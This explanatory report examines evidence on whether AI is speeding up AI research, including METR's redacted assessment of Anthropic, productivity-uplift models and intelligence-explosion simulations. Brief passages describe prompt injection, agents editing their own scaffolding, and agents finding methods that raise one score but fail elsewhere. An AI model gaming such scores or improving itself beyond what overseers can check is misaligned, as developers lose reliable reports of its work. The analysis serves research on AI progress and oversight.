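In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect rapid progress and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But most tests of progress towards it use checkable tasks, so the results may be weak evidence of how well AI can do research as a whole.

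Sceptics cite a July 2026 experiment that tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research. As Salvaggio (2026) describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agents were given research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They had to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then judged their work. The agents handled the engineering but made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

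NeurIPS also rejects most papers by people, so how the agents failed is more informative than the rejections. An agent that can't tell when to abandon an idea wastes compute, and running thousands of copies multiplies the waste. But the experiment tested models from the first half of 2026, and AI is improving so fast that the result may not hold for long.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent gains, helps explain the gap. In this method, a computer checks the answers and uses the results to decide which attempts to reward. This works well for mathematics and code, but much less well for deciding which questions are worth asking, because it may take months to find out whether a question was worthwhile, and experts may disagree even then.

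The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI research is closer to mathematics than sceptics allow. He argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that recent progress in checkable fields is a guide to what will happen in AI research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several ways to check general progress automatically:

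- how well a model predicts text that it has never seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity

He adds that methods developed for one narrow purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and they built reasoning models for mathematics and simple programming. Both now have many other uses.

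Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel was answering, had argued that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't satisfy by cheating. Patel's examples don't fully answer her, because he chose famous successes with hindsight and left out the methods that improved one score and nothing else. Lambert also doubts the measure Patel relies on most, since better text prediction doesn't guarantee a better product. But an automated researcher could check its ideas against many measures at once, and those measures would only need to be right often enough to beat human judgement.

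Results from late 2026 mostly support the idea of a chasm. AI improved rapidly on METR's checkable tasks but did poorly at designing evaluations and at Epoch AI's everyday work. The main evidence against it is that AI is getting better at choosing experiments, although Jaffe and Sherburn measured this on tasks with quick, clear results.

### Whether algorithmic progress is really data progress

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for much of the measured rise in algorithmic efficiency. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on more text, much of it closely matched to the skills that developers test, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to this data.

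Millidge compared this to intensive coaching for an exam. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and explain their reasoning, and commission copies of sites such as Amazon for AI to practise on. He estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. To him, the need for so much coaching suggests that current models lack a basic ability to learn, so he expected human-level AI somewhat later than he had before. He offered all this as an impression from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data.

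Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. The table shows how much less compute the newest versions needed to match the oldest.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Reduction in compute | Average per year |
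|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Model design and training method | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold gain, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap considerably when measured in compute. The combined gain is also far below the usual estimate of threefold a year. The experiment used very small models, which gain a lot from carefully selected text because they can't absorb much text. Many design improvements help mainly with large training runs, and some make those runs possible. The result therefore supports Millidge for small models but is weak evidence about the largest ones.

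Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. But relying on better data doesn't necessarily slow self-improvement. Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could test many changes to data by training models on different versions and comparing the results. Patel says the main improvements in public text collections came from better filtering and from synthetic data, or AI-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can filter and generate text without expertise in any other subject.

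This reply is stronger for pretraining than for post-training. Even for pretraining it is limited, because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. The reply also doesn't cover the expert-written questions and practice tasks that Millidge describes, which companies use mainly after pretraining and which draw on knowledge from outside machine learning.

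The spending on experts also affects estimates of *r*, because measures of research effort that count only staff and compute leave out the people who write the data. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on these people grows three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. If so, including it would change *r* little. If it grows faster than spending on compute, current estimates of *r* are too high.

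Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect a shortage of good data to hold back AI's capabilities. They also cite others who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a shortage would matter less as algorithms improved.

### Knowledge that no dataset contains

Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that AI research itself depends on skills that nobody has recorded, such as running enormous computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and sensing which idea is promising. Even AI that learns efficiently can't learn these skills if there is no data on them.

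Reed considered what would happen if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work to an AI system. He thinks AI developers would need months of recordings before a first attempt, which would fail, and then more time to learn how to use such data. Delays like these might add several years to an intelligence explosion.

A similar shortage affects practice environments, the simulated tasks in which AI learns by trial and error. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Building the tasks requires skilled attackers, and McIntyre says there are a limited number available to hire. He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

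The main reply is that AI can help to build the tasks. In mathematics, for example, AI can write and attempt a large number of problems, and the next model can train on only the solutions that pass a check. Davidson also expects AI researchers to find methods that need much less data, because people can already learn from little. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. If AI learned that efficiently, a small sample of real work might be enough to confirm that skills from simulations carry over.

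The teenager is a less helpful example than it looks, because those 20 hours follow at least 15 years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. Making practice tasks for messy work is also difficult, because a model has to understand the work to simulate it well, but needs data about the work to understand it. Designing a good test is much like designing a good practice task, so METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests that in late 2026, AI still needed a lot of human help to build tasks outside mathematics and code.

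Slow feedback from the real world is another obstacle. Transformer cites Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between driverless cars and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing itself for four hours. Developers of driverless cars needed decades, partly because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on real roads. Slow feedback is a good reason to expect delays in robotics or medicine, but a weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion, because most AI experiments run on computers and finish within hours or weeks.

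Genewein and colleagues think AI might overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by training on its own interactions with simulations and the real world. They also expect friction to eventually slow any explosive growth into an S-curve, but they don't know when. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Both camps in Transformer's article expect AI to need major new methods. One thinks AI researchers would find them within months, and the other expects the search to take perhaps five or 20 years.

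### Acceleration in only some abilities

The feedback loop can speed up even if AI gets better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call capabilities "narrow" if they help AI find better algorithms, and "broad" if they help it do other economically valuable work.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles four times, in six months, three months, two months and one and a half months. Each doubling adds 8 points to AI's research ability. Its broad ability gains 8 points from the first doubling, then 4, 2 and 1, because data about other work is scarce. The monthly gain in research ability rises from 1.3 points to 5.3, while the monthly gain in broad ability falls from 1.3 points to 0.7. After a year of ever faster algorithmic progress, people outside AI companies could reasonably think AI was slowing down.

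Even a narrow acceleration could be important. Cunningham and colleagues say it could cover much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread to other work. Patel expects it to spread quickly, because AI that is excellent at AI research could invent methods that make AI a better learner in general. In his words, GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". It also does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, although both are narrow by human standards. This suggests that broad ability tends to follow narrow ability, but it doesn't show how closely.

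### Temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use a formula to show how a growth spurt stalls when AI can improve only part of training. If training requires two steps whose computing costs add up, overall efficiency, *A*, follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. Each fraction is a cost, so the formula says that the total cost is the cost of one step plus the cost of the other.

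If both efficiencies start at 2, each step takes half a unit, for a total of one. AI can improve only *A*₂, and the feedback loop starts with a strength of 1.5, above the threshold of 1. All else being equal, the loop's strength is proportional to the share of the total taken by the step AI can improve.

| *A*₂ | Overall efficiency (*A*) | Gain from the latest doubling of *A*₂ | Share of cost AI can still reduce | Strength of the loop |
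|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | – | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% | 0.3 |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% | 0.2 |

The loop falls to the threshold after a single doubling, when overall efficiency has risen by only a third. Overall progress stops accelerating even sooner, because less and less of each improvement to *A*₂ carries through to the total.

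Improving the other step then becomes very valuable. With *A*₂ at 32, doubling *A*₁ from 2 to 4 raises overall efficiency from 1.88 to 3.56, a gain of 89%. Human researchers would presumably move to that step, and if AI learned to improve it too, a new spurt would begin. Several spurts close together could look like one long acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster, and least with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test. METR's shorter doubling time could reflect a brief spurt or the start of a lasting acceleration. AI companies could help settle the question by reporting which parts of model building AI has improved and what share of the total cost the other parts make up.

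## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

### Tests against human researchers

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small neural network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

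Comparing 52 with four exaggerates the gap, since a person given several weeks would presumably get well past four. But the rise from three to 52 doesn't depend on the human comparison, and it took only eleven months.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

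Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Most importantly, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that try many ideas against one score can find methods that raise that score but don't work well elsewhere, which is the weakness Lambert sees in narrow targets.

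Mythos Preview chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, but this finding needs similar caution. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had just taken a wrong turn, so the researchers were bound to look bad. It showed each model the work up to that point, and another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. The rise from 51% for the best model of November 2025 is more informative than the 64% itself.

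Whether an agent beats human researchers at a task can also depend on how much money each can spend. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's ability to optimise by its "expenditure horizon", illustrating it with NanoGPT, the public contest to train a small network to GPT-2's level. Suppose people can keep finding improvements at a cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain, while an agent finds a 4% gain for its first $2,000 and nothing after that. With $2,000 each, the agent gains five times as much as people. At $10,000 the two are equal, and at $25,000 people have gained 10% while the agent still has 4%.

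Jaffe and Sherburn's test, which gave models and experts equal compute, avoided some of these problems. The best model's advantage was a factor of 2.3, much smaller than the factor of 52.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

An AI agent's scaffolding, or harness, is the software around its model, including its instructions, memory and tools. Some agents can edit their own scaffolding, test the new version and keep it if it scores better, which looks like recursive self-improvement on a small scale.

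Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, survey this work and describe each round of improvement with a formula:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

Here *k* counts the rounds, *X* is the thing being improved, and Φ (phi) is the feedback on how well *X* works. *I* is the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. *X* can get better every round while *I* stays the same, for example when *I* is a fixed search procedure written by people. The process is fully recursive only if *I* gets better too.

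A rising score on programming tasks doesn't show whether an agent that edits itself has become better at making improvements or only better at programming. For example, an agent might edit itself ten times and raise its score from 40% to 80%. Researchers could then have the first and tenth versions each improve the same unimproved agent, with the same budget and number of attempts. If both versions raise that agent's score from 40% to 50%, the tenth is no better at making improvements, even though it is much better at programming.

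None of the Anthropic tests described above made this comparison, so they don't show that an improved system was better at producing the next improvement. More generally, Liu and colleagues say that better agents aren't enough to show a better ability to improve. They also note that models that correct their own work without outside evidence sometimes make it worse, and that a misleading score can send every later round in the wrong direction.

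The missing comparison matters less inside an AI company, because people there can direct the search for improvements. AI only has to make them more productive, and the question is by how much.

### What developers think and what they do

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some programming tasks but not others. The developers were 19% slower with AI (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), but they thought it had made them about 20% faster, according to Thomas Kwa of METR. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown, and the models of that time were far weaker than those of late 2026.

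METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but could not get a reliable result, because developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Some posts online claimed that the new study found an 18% productivity gain, but Bowley says they misread it. The developers who refuse to give up AI are probably those who gain the most from it, so a trial without them would tend to underestimate the benefit. Their refusal is some evidence that AI had become useful, but people can also prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

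METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was that AI had multiplied it by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. The median for speed was 3 times, but METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value. When METR used the same wording to ask about different dates, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

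The March 2025 figure is doubtful because METR's trial found that AI made developers 19% slower at about that time. If the respondents had been slowed as much, they would have produced about 0.84 times as much as without AI, so their recalled figure of 1.3 would be too high by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce the 2026 figure from 2 to 1.3. The two groups were different people doing different work, so this only indicates how large the error could be.

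AI changes which tasks people choose, so even an accurate measure of speed-up can be misleading. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. For example, an engineer might use AI to build an elaborate chart in one hour that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She would not have made it without AI, because it was worth only two hours of her time. AI made her 20 times as fast at the chart, but she produced only twice as much value as she usually does in an hour.

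### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

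Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic presumably hadn't considered the job worth four years of anyone's time, so the estimate doesn't mean that it saved four years of planned work.

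Kwa nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. In his simplest model, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding used to take a fraction β of a researcher's time and code output rises by a factor *M* while the rest stays the same, then

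uplift = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives √8, or about 2.8.

But other work may hold researchers back however much code they have. Kwa's more general model allows for this by using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which the elasticity, σ, measures how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. The table shows what each value of σ would imply if code output has risen eightfold.

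| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers with faster tools will shift time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold rise Anthropic reported.

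The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set to one half for simplicity. The uplift is 1.9 times if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3 times if it took 70%. For the uplift to be more than 2 times, coding must have taken more than a third of their time, even if every line of code is as valuable as before.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in work done. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks done with AI involved somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. With that reduction, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of his model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Researchers may also write code that contributes little, or spend too long coding because AI has made it more fun. Kwa thinks one or more of these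 effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below two, and he gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Wordier code can't easily explain the recent growth, though. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier.

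Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, when the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the fourfold speed-up were real, the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The article considers this very unlikely.

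Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of its employees as evidence that its AI could not yet automate research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey was weak evidence for it because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

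These figures describe how much more work people get done with AI. Research also needs compute, so overall progress speeds up by less. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the overall research speedup equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, a labour uplift of 2.8 times makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5 times. This can reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

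### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside measurement of how fast a company is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw scores for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing data.

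Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how the estimate varies.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
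| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score and not, for example, the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The range in the second row comes largely from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

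The figure of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. By April 2026, Epoch AI had found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures, which its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes to reasoning models. But the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes a year of them, and they can't easily explain a change that began in October 2025.

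The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change. Including the newer internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report on one of its models.

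METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

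AI still mostly helps people do AI research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". Brinsa reports one researcher's account that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some ideas untested, and that with AI they now try many more.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the details.

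### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and measures of progress at intermediate stages of development. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers speed up.

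Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. That is possible, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The team did not all agree, even after seeing everything.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors like rapid progress, so Anthropic had an interest in looking fast, and it controlled what the public saw. But simple exaggeration doesn't explain everything Anthropic said. In August, it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", a lower figure than METR's, and in September its chief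 executive called for the industry to slow down.

The private version of that August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

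Bot Mutiny describes two further limits on METR's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

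### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

| Quantity | Speed-up | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | About 2 times | METR's estimate is right |
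| Software progress | 2 to 3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate |
| Research labour at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 times | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
| Research labour now | About 10 times | Ideas have become harder to find at the faster pace |

Cotra measures overall progress by effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better software has to supply all the extra progress. When software used to account for a fraction *s* of progress, measured in logarithms, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to become

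1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. That is three times if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She lowers it to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller than METR estimated and AI may not have caused all of it. The industry-wide growth rates, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for efficiency, put *s* at about 0.4 and would require software progress to be 3.5 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that a point on the capability index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute.

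Going from software to labour depends on how far researchers can make up for scarce compute. Cotra assumes that software progress is proportional to

√(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. This assumes a CES function with equal weights and ρ = 0. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

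| Assumption | Labour needed for 2 times the software progress | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal weights, ρ = −1 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is evidence about compute bottlenecks. If AI labour has really made software progress more than twice as fast, compute bottlenecks can't limit the speed-up to a factor of two. Sceptics who believe in that limit would have to argue that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks or that something else caused it.

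Cotra's final step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. She suggests this brings the uplift needed today to about ten times, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

The simple growth model from earlier shows how uncertain this step is. Suppose the returns to research, *r*, are 1, λ is 1, algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, and the acceleration has lasted six months. If software progress has been twice as fast throughout, efficiency is now 1.7 times as high as it would have been on the old trend. This requires 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5, times as much research effort as the old trend, and 12 times as much labour. If software progress has been three times as fast, the same calculation gives 81 times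 as much labour. Few people would believe that Anthropic's researchers have become 81 times as productive, so either software progress has sped up less than threefold or some other assumption is wrong. For example, *r* may be higher, or the acceleration may have built up gradually.

The next table checks METR's figure by working in the other direction, from different estimates of labour uplift to how much faster overall progress would be. It uses Cotra's square-root rule, assumes software previously supplied half of progress, and ignores diminishing returns.

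| Labour uplift | Source | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Kwa's central estimate, spring 2026 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | Cotra, October 2026 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The spring estimates imply much less acceleration than METR found in autumn. AI may have become far more useful in between, since Anthropic's staff had newer internal models by the autumn. Alternatively, the true acceleration may be closer to a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, which is within METR's range.

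Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate agrees surprisingly well with the staff's figure of 12. This is weak confirmation, because the staff's figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees voted with emoji reactions. Brinsa reports that METR treated it as very loose evidence. People's impressions of their own speed had already proved badly wrong in the 2025 trial.

Cotra explains that a tenfold uplift would be as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passed outside. That is much more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get much less than ten times as much done. She extrapolates from this to superintelligence within about a year. On her own square-root rule, though, ten times the labour only about triples total research effort, which meets the threshold of 15% per ECI point only if the tripling happened within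 about eight ECI points.

Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company said it "may imminently meet". The threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR compared progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but that period included a slow stretch for Anthropic, so twice its pace could be less than twice the company's earlier best. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

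### Signs outside Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research generally, discoveries should be arriving faster. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every public record of discoveries they could find and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. They counted any advance in public knowledge, whether or not AI was known to have helped. This approach avoids having to decide who deserves credit for each discovery, but it can't show what caused any change.

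Cunningham and Rush found that discoveries of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, though mathematics is harder to measure. Discoveries of optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically. This is some evidence against a large speed-up in AI research, because optimisation is the category closest to it. The evidence is limited because AI companies keep their best methods secret, and Cunningham and Rush consider it quite plausible that these companies are making undisclosed discoveries. Their study also came out in August, before the Navier–Stokes solution and the end of METR's visit to Anthropic.

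The contrast between security and optimisation may come from how much compute each attempt takes. An agent can search existing software for flaws without training anything, but finding a better training method requires experiments. This explanation would fit the argument that compute limits AI research more than it limits other work.

OpenAI has published less about its own acceleration, but in November 2026 it released data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR describes the fall as "several times faster" in one version of its summary and about seven times faster in another.

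Taken literally, this would be a far greater acceleration than Anthropic's. Loss normally falls by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. At the industry's usual rates, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. It would have to grow about 3,400-fold a year for loss to fall three times as fast, and more than 100-million-fold a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. Such growth is so implausible that something else must explain much of the change. OpenAI may have found a single large improvement, trained on text more like its test data, or made slow progress before 2026. A jump in training compute could also contribute.

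Pretraining loss also combines the effects of compute, data and algorithms, and doesn't show how much of the work AI did. OpenAI reported that AI coding systems were using 100 times as much of its research compute as six months earlier. This shows that AI is doing a great deal more, but not how much faster research is going as a result. To measure the speedup, outsiders would need to know how much compute each training run used and have an estimate of how much progress the same researchers would have made without AI.

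## Forecasts of how fast and how far progress would go

Measurements so far cover a period in which people still do the most important research, so forecasters need a model to estimate what would happen after AI takes over that work. The most explicit model is a simulation in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts on the day an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI researchers, each as capable as the person replaced and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour.

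### How the simulation works

From that day on, the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody pauses development for safety checks. The simulation repeats three steps:

1. The chips supply AI labour in proportion to the quality of the software.
2. Labour and experiment compute, which count equally, produce better software.
3. Better software supplies more labour.

It moves forward one doubling of software at a time:

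length of the next doubling = length of this doubling × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

The returns to research, *r*, count only labour here. The exponent *p* determines how much extra labour speeds up research. With *p* = 0.3, twice the labour makes research 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. Progress accelerates while *r* is above 1, as in the simpler growth model, but this simulation also limits how good software can get. Every doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at that limit.

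Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They assume that software had been doubling every three months on this measure and had supplied half of all AI progress. Eight doublings therefore equal one year of AI progress at the old pace.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
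| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Five AI researchers estimated the initial speed-up, meaning how much 900 times the labour would accelerate AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software alone. When they considered each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple formula gives 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easy improvements.

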